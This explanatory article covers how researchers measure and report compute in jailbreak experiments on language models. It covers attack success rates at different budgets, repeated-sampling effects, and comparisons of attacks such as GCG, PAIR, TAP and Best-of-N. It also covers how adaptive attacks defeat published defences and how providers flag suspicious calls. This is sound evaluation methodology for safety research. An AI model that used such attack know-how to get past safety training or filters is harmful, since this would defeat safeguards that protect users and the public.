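# Reporting the compute used in AI safety experiments

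## Attack and defence experiments and the resources they use

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safety training or filters should prevent. Researchers search for jailbreaks to test how well existing safeguards and proposed defences hold. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

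Measuring an attack success rate (ASR) takes responses from the model under attack, often responses from other models, and hours of processor time and electricity. A compute record is the table or file in which researchers report the resources an experiment used. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) complain that most papers report an attack at a single setting, typically the one that maximises ASR for the available resources, without adequately showing how success trades off against compute. Readers of such papers have to guess how much compute the attack used.

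### One attack on one model

The experiment starts from a list of harmful requests, commonly 100 to 500 of them. Lists this short leave a good deal of statistical noise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 58%, at 95% confidence. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many requests, and so roughly four times the compute, which is one reason researchers keep their lists short.

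Each request then goes through a loop. The attack produces a prompt, the target model (the model under attack) generates a response, and a judge, usually another model, classifies the response as harmful or not. If the response is classified as harmful, the loop ends and the request counts as a success. Otherwise the attack tries again until it exhausts its budget, which is the maximum amount of a stated resource that a method may use in an experiment. Many methods use the last response to shape the next prompt.

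He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, put this loop into symbols. They give each of n requests at most B target calls, where a target call is one response generated by the target model. (Ten responses that come back from a single batched query count as ten.) The judge returns 1 or 0 for each response. A request scores s(B) = 1 if any of its first B responses earned a 1, and the success rate at that budget is the average of the scores:

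ASR@B = (1/n) · Σ s(B)

They also compute the average number of target calls per request. A request that first succeeds at call b contributes b, and one that never succeeds contributes B. The "@B" matters because the same attack has a different ASR at every budget, and the ranking of attacks can change with the budget.

Failed attacks can account for most of an experiment's calls to the target model. Suppose an attack is tried on 100 requests, with at most 20 target calls per request. It succeeds on 60 requests, after an average of five calls, and fails on the other 40. The successes use 300 target calls and the failures use 800, so measuring the 60% success rate takes 1,100 target calls. If an attacker model writes every prompt and a judge model reads every response, the experiment also uses 1,100 attacker calls and 1,100 judge calls.

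Real attacks rarely make exactly one attacker call per target call. ReNeLLM, one of the 11 attacks that He and colleagues compared, averaged only 3.9 target calls per request across five target models, but it may call its attacker model repeatedly before it sends anything to the target. Other methods use fixed templates or random variation instead of an attacker model.

### What happens inside a call

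The number of calls is an imperfect measure of compute because some calls use more than others. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that developers adjust during training; an "8B" model has about eight billion of them. A forward pass runs tokens through all the model's layers to predict what comes next. Generating an answer takes about one forward pass per new token, so longer answers use more compute, as do larger models.

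A backward pass works through a model's layers in reverse and computes gradients, which measure how much a small change in an input or a parameter would change a chosen score. Training and gradient-based attacks both require backward passes. Gradient-based attacks therefore need a copy of some model's weights, whereas a black-box attack needs only the ability to send text and read the reply.

The underlying common unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A TFLOP is a trillion of these. FLOPs measure an amount of arithmetic, but hardware makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates FLOPs from parameter and token counts. It identifies four places where a single step of an attack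 can use them: forward passes through the target, backward passes through the target, the attacker model and the judge.

Two well-known attacks, GCG and PAIR, use very different amounts of compute. GCG, which is gradient-based, needs 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request at its default settings, by Beyer and colleagues' count, plus one response from the target and one verdict from the judge. PAIR, which uses an attacker model, needs up to 60 responses each from the target, attacker and judge. At 500 tokens per response, the target and attacker responses take 60,000 forward passes. GCG therefore does far more arithmetic, even though it needs only one target response and PAIR may need 60. The gap is wider than the pass counts suggest, since each GCG pass runs a whole sequence of tokens through the model (80 to 120 on average in Ehghaghi and colleagues' runs), while a pass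 during generation usually adds just one token.

Two experiments can both be listed as GCG in a results table but use very different amounts of compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for at most ten steps with 128 candidate prompts per step. That is at most 1,280 candidate evaluations per request, 1/200 of the default number.

### Adding a defence and running it again

The most important distinction in accounting for a defence's compute is between compute used once and compute used each time the model is used. Retraining the target to refuse more reliably takes a fixed amount of compute, however many people later use the model. A filter that reads every answer uses additional compute each time. Many defences involve both kinds, since a filter also has to be trained.

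Suppose the researchers in the invented example add such a filter and rerun the attack. It now succeeds on 20 requests, at the tenth call on average.

| | No defence | With filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASR at 20 target calls | 60% | 20% |
| Target calls | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| Attacker calls | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| Judge calls | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| Filter calls | 0 | 1,800 |
| All model calls | 3,300 | 7,200 |

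Testing a stronger defence or a model that is harder to break takes more compute, because the attack uses its full budget on every request where it fails. He et al. gave a repeated-sampling attack up to 100 calls to the target model per request. The attack used an average of 27.4 calls against the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, where its success rate was 96%, and 64.2 against OpenAI's GPT-4o, where its success rate was 54.5%. Over the 200 requests tested, that is about 5,500 calls for Llama-3.1-8B and 12,800 for GPT-4o.

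A fair test of a defence needs two more things that the table leaves out. The first is a set of harmless requests, to check that the defence has not made the model refuse those as well (over-refusal). This check takes little compute because it needs only one response per request, as Beyer and colleagues point out. The second is an adaptive attack, which researchers design or tune against the particular defence and which can take a lot of resources. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences with ASRs above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. Developing such attacks involves trial settings and abandoned runs that the final ASR does not reflect.

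Tuning and failed runs are the parts of an experiment most likely to be left out of a record, because no result depends on them directly. A group can also report using little compute while increasing the total used across the field. Beyer and colleagues argue that when a group saves compute by testing on its own subset of requests, later researchers often have to retrain models and rerun every competing method on that subset before they can compare results.

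### Hardware, hours and energy

Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many operations in parallel. A GPU-hour is one GPU of a stated type reserved for one hour, whether or not it is busy. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that it performs in that time. An hour at low utilisation counts as a full GPU-hour but yields few FLOPs, so GPU-hours and FLOPs are not interchangeable.

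Descriptions of hardware often blur capacity, the equipment a researcher has, with consumption, the amount of it an experiment used. Ehghaghi and colleagues report both. They ran every job for their three attacks on one NVIDIA L40S GPU with 48 GB of memory, but the attacks used different amounts of GPU time. A GCG run took 3 to 10 GPU-hours, while a run of either of the other two attacks took about 0.5 to 1. Each run covered one model, 200 requests, ten steps and one random seed (the starting value for the random choices). They repeated each configuration with ten seeds, so GCG took roughly 30 to 100 GPU-hours per model. Readers could learn almost nothing about the compute each attack used from the hardware description alone.

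Code-breaking provides a larger example. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors, and cryptographers use a published series of such numbers as test cases. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number in the series, which were found on 19 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Its consumption was therefore about 263,000 GPU-hours, and the capacity needed to finish in ten days was an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once. With 110 GPUs of the same type, the same work would have taken a little over three months.

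Power is likewise a rate, measured in watts or kilowatts, while energy is the total over time, measured in kilowatt-hours. Stamm-Wilbrandt factored a much smaller RSA number, of 140 digits, on a six-core desktop computer and measured its power draw with a wattmeter. The machine drew 0.12 kilowatts for a little over 11 hours, using 1.33 kilowatt-hours. A processor's power rating alone is not enough to work out how much energy an experiment used.

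### Work factor

The IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor* entry, adapted from a US government glossary, defines this long-standing computer security term as an estimate of the effort or time an adversary with specified expertise and resources would need to overcome a protective measure. The estimate for the same measure can vary greatly with the adversary's resources. A password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which is a serious obstacle to a person typing guesses at a keyboard, but a machine that tries a million per second can get through them all in under half a second.

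Anyone can factor any RSA number given enough time, so a key's security depends on its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Factoring a 250-digit number in 2020 took roughly 2,700 core-years (a core is one processing unit of an ordinary processor), spread over tens of thousands of machines for a few months, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Work factors change as methods improve, so they should be reported with a date. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, have since found ways to attack 1024-bit keys with fewer resources, while keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

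Ehghaghi and colleagues want researchers to ask the same kind of question about language models. They imagine one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have a 100% attack success rate, although attacking the second takes ten times the effort. They think defenders should try to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic adversaries, and need not aim for perfect robustness.

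The analogy holds only up to a point. Nobody has a formula for the minimum effort a jailbreak requires, as one has for the number of four-letter passwords. An experiment measures the resources used by the attacks that somebody thought to try, which is at best an upper limit on the work factor. A jailbreak can also work on many requests, whereas factoring one RSA key does not open the next. He et al. found that a single fixed template obtained harmful answers to 62% of requests from Llama-3.1-8B, with one call to the target model per request. Using the template on another request takes almost no extra effort, but a count of calls leaves out the effort that went into writing it.

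### Three purposes of a compute record

Researchers may want a compute record for fair comparison, reproduction or environmental accounting, and a record that serves one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

To compare methods fairly, researchers must measure the same resource in the same way for each one. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the attack success rate (ASR) and comparing methods on the other. The relevant figures are the amount of the resource used per request, such as target calls or FLOPs, and the ASR at each amount.

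Someone who wants to repeat an experiment needs the original settings, even where they make comparisons between attacks unequal. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that rebuilds published attacks as runnable code, keeps each attack at the configuration in its own paper because a uniform budget might change how the attack was meant to operate. It reports the mean number of tokens per query as a separate measure of resource use. Reproduction also depends on details that total calls or hours don't capture. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one model under several reasonable set-ups, which differed in details such as the numerical precision of the weights and the template that wraps each message, and the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%.

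Environmental accounting requires the whole project's energy use in kilowatt-hours, including tuning and failed runs. It also requires the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, and the carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour of the local electricity supply. None of these figures can be calculated from calls per request. Researchers who attack a commercial model may be unable to report them, because the model runs on the provider's hardware and the researchers see only the replies and the invoice.

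## How unequal budgets distort comparisons

An attack that gets 392 tries at each request will usually score higher than one that gets a single try, even if it is the weaker attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found such a comparison in a published paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, both against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. For GCG, they ran 500 optimisation steps and then generated one response per request. For their own attack, they generated eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 for the judge. So 89% is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, and 31% is the share for which the only response was harmful.

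Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. We can't tell from the two numbers whether GCG is the better attack. Judging 392 of the prompts that GCG produced on the way to its final one would have made the comparison more equal.

### Success after repeated tries

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

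1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 67.2% | 98.8% | about 100% |

An attack that works once in a hundred tries looks negligible in a single-try test, but it has a 50% chance of working at least once in 69 tries and a 98% chance in 392.

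More tries can raise the success rate even of an unmodified request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature (the setting for how random a model's choice of words is), and 83% of the requests got at least one response that was judged harmful. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% with a single response, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of the 160 requests are not harmful. Still, most of the other jailbreak methods scored below 60% on this model, which is worse than repeating the plain request. Any new method that gets many tries ought to beat repeated plain requests.

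The formula requires independent tries. Attacks that vary a prompt at random nearly meet this condition. PAIR and similar attacks use each response to write the next prompt, so p changes from one try to the next. Resending the same prompt to a model at temperature zero adds almost nothing, because the model will give much the same answer.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to one request, but an ASR is an average over many, and some are far harder than others. For example, if every request in one set has a 20% chance of success per try, and in another set half the requests have a 39% chance and half have 1%, both sets average 20% on the first try. After 20 tries, the uniform set reaches 99% and the mixed set 59%. Even after 100 tries, the mixed set reaches only 82%, because many of the hard requests still haven't succeeded. For any number of tries n above 1, a mixed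 set has a lower ASR than a uniform set with the same first-try average, because (1 − p)ⁿ is a convex function of p.

The single-try rate is therefore a poor predictor of how often an attack will succeed with more tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of the Llama 2 models, the single-try ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures had reduced the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which can be enough for at least one of 49 tries to succeed.

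Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the pattern on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly, along a power law, because a small group of requests with tiny values of p made up most of the remaining failures. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than a power law because every request had succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no such group to slow the decline.

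Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method. They assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large n this gives

ASR@n ≈ 1 − C · n^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. A small α means many requests with p close to zero, and slow progress. At α = 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, halving the number of unbroken requests takes 5.7 times as many tries. If every request had p = 1%, another 69 tries would halve it each time.

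A test of the method on three attacks, two target models and two judges used 100 tries per request to predict the attack success rate (ASR) at 1,000 tries. The simplest forecast, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n tries, was off by 12.04 percentage points on average and was nearly always too low. The fitted curve was off by 1.66 points. The simple forecast fails on requests with no successes in the first 100 tries, because it predicts that they will never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% per try has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, but a less than 1% chance of none in 1,000. A fit of this kind holds only for the attack, target, judge and set of requests it came from.

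ASR rises with more tries at different rates for different attacks, so the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that ADV-LLM, which uses a specially trained attacker model, had the higher ASR on a single try. An attack based on random variation had overtaken it by the 15th try, and at 1,000 tries reached 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety rankings of models can also change when repeated sampling is taken into account.

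### Eleven attacks at equal budgets

The Fair ASR study, which He and colleagues published in August 2026, measured such crossings across 11 black-box attacks. DeepInception, CipherChat and CodeAttack use fixed templates, while Best-of-N repeatedly samples random variations. The other seven rely on an attacker model: PAIR, TAP, ReNeLLM, AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo, GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming.

The targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models (20B and 120B) and GPT-4o. Each attack could call the target up to 100 times per request. Refusals, blocked responses and warm-up calls all counted towards this budget, while attacker calls were counted separately. The requests came from two standard lists, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and Meta's LlamaGuard4 judged the answers. All seven model-driven attacks used the same small attacker model,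 Qwen2.5-7B, and He and colleagues then repeated the runs with Mistral-7B as the attacker.

Because they recorded when each request first succeeded, they could plot ASR@B, the success rate within B target calls, for every budget from 1 to 100. The average number of target calls is the area above that curve:

average target calls = Σ (1 − ASR@b), summed from b = 0 to B − 1, with ASR@0 = 0

Each request stops using calls after its first success, so the average number of calls can distinguish attacks with the same final success rate. Best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming both reached 96.0% against Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, but Best-of-N used an average of 27.4 target calls and Rainbow Teaming used 17.9. The study gives no average for the three attacks with fixed templates because they stop when they run out of templates.

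On the same model and requests, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five target calls. At 100 calls it trailed by 91.5% to 96.0%. The early gap amounts to 34 requests out of 200 and the late one to only nine, so the second half of the reversal would be weak evidence by itself. The averages over all five targets on JailbreakBench show the same crossing, however, with a wider gap at the end:

| ASR within | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
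| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

Among the eight attacks without fixed templates, PAIR ranks last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. Reporting only the five-call results could therefore make PAIR look strong without misstating anything. ReNeLLM ranks first at every budget. Whether some other rankings hold across budgets depends on the target. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench, TAP was still far ahead of Best-of-N at 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%.

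He and colleagues also randomly resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the targets, to check whether the curves depended on a few unusual requests. The curves kept their general shapes, but the ranges for some attacks overlapped at particular budgets. This check doesn't measure how much the results would vary if a random attack were run again. They may vary by a few percentage points, since Best-of-N, which uses no attacker model, averaged 81.3% on HarmBench in the results with Qwen and 78.4% in those with Mistral.

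Simple methods did well at equal budgets. Best-of-N reached 81.3%, higher than every attack that uses an attacker model except ReNeLLM. CodeAttack's eight templates averaged 90.7% over the five targets. One of those templates reached 62% against Llama-3.1-8B with a single call, more than PAIR or Best-of-N reached with ten. But DeepInception, also a set of eight templates, averaged only 24.1%.

These targets were far from new by August 2026. A smaller run tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 calls per request and a different judge. CodeAttack averaged 18.3% and Best-of-N 7.0%, while TAP and ReNeLLM each reached about 35%. Simple methods may therefore have succeeded in good part because the earlier models were old, although the smaller budget also lowered Best-of-N's result.

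### Few target calls, many attacker calls

ReNeLLM averaged 3.9 target calls per request, by far the fewest in the study, partly because it screens prompts before sending them to the target. A filter checks every rewritten prompt, and if the prompt fails, the attacker model tries again, up to ten times. A count of target calls includes none of this work.

He and colleagues therefore asked how large a target-call budget each attack needed to reach a given ASR, and how many attacker calls it had used on average by then. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench:

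| Attack | Target-call budget for 60% ASR | Attacker calls | Target-call budget for 90% ASR | Attacker calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 | not reached | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 | not reached | – |

One attack Pareto-dominates another if it uses no more of either resource and less of at least one. At 60%, PAIR dominates AutoDAN-Turbo and GPTFuzzer, so anyone who cares about these two resources would choose PAIR over either. The remaining four attacks form the Pareto frontier, where saving target calls means using more attacker calls. At 90%, only ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming remain on the frontier. Choosing between them depends on how much a target call is worth compared with an attacker call, which can't be determined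 from the data.

The trade-off depends on the set-up. In another set-up, with Llama-3.1-70B as the target, HarmBench requests and Mistral as the attacker model, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate with a budget of one target call and 3.83 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of seven target calls to reach the same rate and used 3.79 attacker calls, so ReNeLLM made almost no extra attacker calls here. The counts somewhat understate ReNeLLM's compute, since they leave out the calls to its filter.

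### Single-try and many-try attacks

In their position paper, Beyer and colleagues make a broader distinction between single-trial attacks such as GCG, which optimise a prompt and then test one response, and many-trial attacks, which collect and judge responses until one succeeds or the budget runs out. They don't think either kind is better in general. Generating many prompts with little computation each may save time or money, but it takes many responses from the target, and a provider could notice the stream of near-identical requests. A single-trial attack puts more computation into a prompt that is likely to work. They want papers to distinguish between the two kinds. When attacks differ in both budget and success rate, comparing them usually means little unless one is better on every measure.

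Many-trial attacks also gain more from a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the same formula as before, with the judge's error rate in place of p, gives a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless responses. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would reduce the effect. Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers check flagged responses by hand, especially for many-trial attacks.

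*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests the concern with more than 6,000 human labels. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people agreed were harmful. This correction is crude, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. But the result is still a reason for caution about Best-of-N's late gains in the Fair ASR study, where the main results rest on a single automated judge.

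A study of multi-turn attacks, which spread a request over several messages in a conversation, varied both the budget and the judge. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five of them on 159 requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The ASRs against GPT-4o were:

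| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Equal small budget, own judge | Equal small budget, three judges agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo rises from fourth place to first. For ActorBreaker, the budget mattered most. FITD's fall has almost nothing to do with the budget, since it also scored 17.6% with the original settings under the three-judge rule. Requiring all three judges to agree is strict and will exclude some real successes, but equalising only the budgets would have left FITD level with Crescendo.

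### Differences that remain at equal budgets

A budget on target calls does not control for the quality of the attacker model. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen with Mistral, PAIR's average on JailbreakBench rose from 54.4% to 62.6%, while Rainbow Teaming's fell from 77.2% to 66.4%. Rainbow Teaming led TAP with Qwen but trailed it with Mistral. AutoDAN's HarmBench average rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. Both attacker models are small and of similar size, so these results don't show what effect a much stronger one would have. Using the same attacker model for every method is fair in one sense, but it favours methods that suit that model.

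Equal limits can also push an attack away from the settings its designers chose. X-Teaming normally starts over with a new strategy when a conversation fails, but Zhang and colleagues ruled out restarts in the equal-budget test. Some of its loss may come from that rule rather than from having fewer exchanges. Leaving every attack at its published settings, however, makes the budgets unequal again. Beyer and colleagues give the example of GCG, which looks inefficient at its default number of steps but can reach a substantial ASR with far fewer. Giving every method the same chance to adapt to the budget would be fairer, but each would then need its own trial runs.

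Calls also differ in how much compute they use. He and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens per response for ordinary models and 3,072 for reasoning models, and a count of calls treats a short refusal like a long answer. Whether to count calls or arithmetic operations is a separate choice, and it matters a great deal for GCG, which uses a single response but hundreds of thousands of passes through the target.

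Work done before the experiment is even harder to equalise. In the Fair ASR comparison, CodeAttack uses eight finished templates and makes no attacker calls, while PAIR has to write its prompts within the budget. Whoever wrote the templates probably tried and dropped others, using target calls that were never counted. He et al. acknowledge that their measure omits this work. The omission matters little to someone who can download the templates, but a good deal to a defender who wants to know how much effort the next set would take.

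## Choosing which resources to count

Different attackers are limited by different resources. Someone attacking a commercial model through an ordinary account may lose the account after a burst of suspicious calls. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can make as many calls as their hardware allows, and runs out of processor time first. A company's own testers may have plenty of calls and processor time but too few skilled people. A useful unit measures a resource that the attacker or the reader is short of and that researchers can observe.

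### Calls and tokens

A count of calls to the target model stays the same regardless of hardware, price or model size, and both the attacker and the provider can observe it. It suits attackers who face quotas and suspensions, and defenders who monitor traffic.

The count excludes work between calls, such as ReNeLLM's screening of its prompts. In the first of two test stages in *JailbreakSkill* (2026), ReNeLLM made 26.5 attacker calls and 24.7 calls to its safety filter per seed request, so almost half of the calls that prepared its prompts were to the filter.

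Token counts measure how much text the models read and write, so a long answer counts for more than a one-line refusal. They suit anyone who uses commercial models, since providers usually bill by the token. Token counts don't depend on price or hardware, but they are hard to compare across models. Model families divide text into tokens differently, and a token takes nearly nine times as much arithmetic in a 70B model as in an 8B one. *Jailbreak Foundry* found that PAIR used far more tokens per query than ReNeLLM, although both had high success rates. Readers also need the number of queries to convert tokens per query into a total.

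Input and output tokens need separate counts. A model reads a prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill, and can store the results and reuse them for further responses to the same prompt. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) writes the compute of an attack that sends N different prompts and collects M responses to each as

compute = N · (r + M)

where r is the compute for reading one prompt, measured in responses. If r = 1, then 100 prompts with one response each use 200 units of compute, while ten prompts with ten responses each use 110. Both attacks make 100 target calls.

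The choice of unit can change which attack is best. In the model that *Escaping Alignment* uses, a new prompt is always at least as good a use of a target call as another response to an old prompt. But in a fitted example, an attacker who wanted to use arithmetic most efficiently would sample 4.3 responses per prompt at r = 1 and 9.1 at r = 4.

### FLOPs, hours and energy

FLOPs don't depend on the chip or on how many jobs run at once, but estimating them requires the model's size, which researchers may not know. They are useful for comparing methods on models with public weights, especially when one method uses gradients and another doesn't.

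GPU-hours are easy to obtain on a shared cluster because the scheduling software normally records them. The count depends on the type of GPU, the quality of the code and the utilisation, so it means little without a description of the hardware. It is useful to someone who wants to repeat the experiment and has to reserve machines.

Wall-clock time is the time from start to finish. Anyone can observe it, but it depends heavily on how much of the work runs in parallel. For example, 1,800 calls that take three seconds each would take an hour and a half in sequence, or 90 seconds if 60 run at a time. Rate limits and queues can lengthen wall-clock time without adding computation. This measure is useful to a defender who wants to know whether there would be time to notice an attack and respond.

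Energy use depends on the hardware, how heavily it is used and the data centre's cooling, and only someone with access to the machines can measure it directly. It matters for environmental accounting but seldom limits an attacker, for whom it is mainly an electricity cost.

### The dispute over FLOPs and calls

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for FLOPs as the main unit. Changing the GPU, the software or the batch size can change running time by orders of magnitude without making an attack easier or harder, and these changes don't affect the FLOP count. Every component of an attack uses FLOPs, so gradient steps, attacker calls and judge calls can be plotted on one axis. Ehghaghi and colleagues add that energy, GPU-hours and money can be calculated by multiplying FLOPs by a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract, so rankings by FLOPs should also hold for those measures.

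Their results show why a common axis is useful. GCG, PAIR and a template attack all had a 100% success rate within ten steps against a base model with no safety training (Tulu3-8B), so a table of success rates at ten steps would have shown no difference between them. But to reach 50%, GCG needed an average of 59 TFLOPs per request, while the template attack needed nine.

The conversion from FLOPs to other units is less reliable. The conversion factor depends on the attack as well as the machine, because processors usually reach much higher utilisation when they evaluate many prompts in parallel, as in GCG, than when they generate one response token by token. An attack that runs at 5% utilisation needs eight times as many GPU-hours for the same arithmetic as one that runs at 40%, which could reverse a ranking. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs may not reflect limits on memory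 bandwidth, latency and parallel work.

Attacking a larger model also takes more FLOPs, even if the model is no harder to break. GCG needed 20 TFLOPs to reach 50% success against the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5, and about 400 against the 7B version. Some of this increase reflects greater resistance, since the success rate after ten steps was 99% against the smaller model and 73% against the larger one. But the larger model also has roughly 15 times as many parameters, and much of the twentyfold increase comes from the computation needed to run it. Someone who attacks a model through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to a model on the provider's computers) doesn't perform that computation.

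He et al. object that adding up FLOPs combines resources with different constraints. For example, by Ehghaghi et al.'s formula and average text lengths, one step of the template attack against a 7B target takes about 3.5 TFLOPs for the target's response and about 32 TFLOPs for the judge, an 8B model that reads about 2,000 tokens. A real attacker could often read the response instead of running a judge.

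He and colleagues also object that nobody outside the provider can calculate a closed model's FLOPs. This is true of the target model, and Ehghaghi and colleagues leave closed frontier models to future work. But it doesn't justify omitting FLOPs for the other components. He and colleagues used open attacker models, so they could have estimated those models' FLOPs.

They favor counting target calls because every black-box attack makes them, researchers can count them directly, and providers ration them. Commercial services impose quotas and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious requests. These points are true, but calls are only a rough measure of exposure to detection. In He and colleagues' tests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, one version of an attack made 1,198 calls, and the provider's interface marked 15.1% of them as filtered. Another version made 1,580 calls, with 40.4% filtered.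 Total calls rose by about a third, but filtered calls rose about 3.5 times, from roughly 181 to 638. A study concerned with detection should therefore report filtered calls separately.

A count of target calls can also miss most of an attack's computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG prompts on a 0.5B model and then used them on an 8B model from another generation. The prompts succeeded on 15% of requests within ten steps. A count of calls to the 8B model would include none of the optimisation.

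Neither side has shown that one unit is enough. Target calls are the better main measure for attacks on closed models, reported alongside tokens and attacker-side computation. FLOPs are better for comparing computation on open models, if researchers list them separately for the target, attacker and judge. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out tokens and prices.

### Recording several resources

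*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox of 12 attacks that logs queries, wall-clock time and FLOPs. It separates optimisation (searching for a prompt) from sampling (collecting responses to it). With separate figures, readers can compare GCG, which uses nearly all its computation for optimisation, with Best-of-N under whichever budget matters to them, without rerunning either attack.

The toolbox evaluates prompts at every optimisation step by default, so researchers can also use its logs to see what an attack would have achieved with a smaller budget. Of the four other toolkits in the paper's comparison, three had no such tracking, and the fourth, garak, recorded only the wall-clock time of an entire run.

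Anyone who uses these logs should check the definitions. *AdversariaLLM* defines the query count as the number of forward passes, whereas He and colleagues count responses. A default GCG run could be 256,000 queries by the first definition and one target call by the second. In the published log format, the FLOPs field for each step excludes sampling, so it doesn't give the attack's total. The toolbox focuses on open-weight models and doesn't yet directly support defences added around a model.

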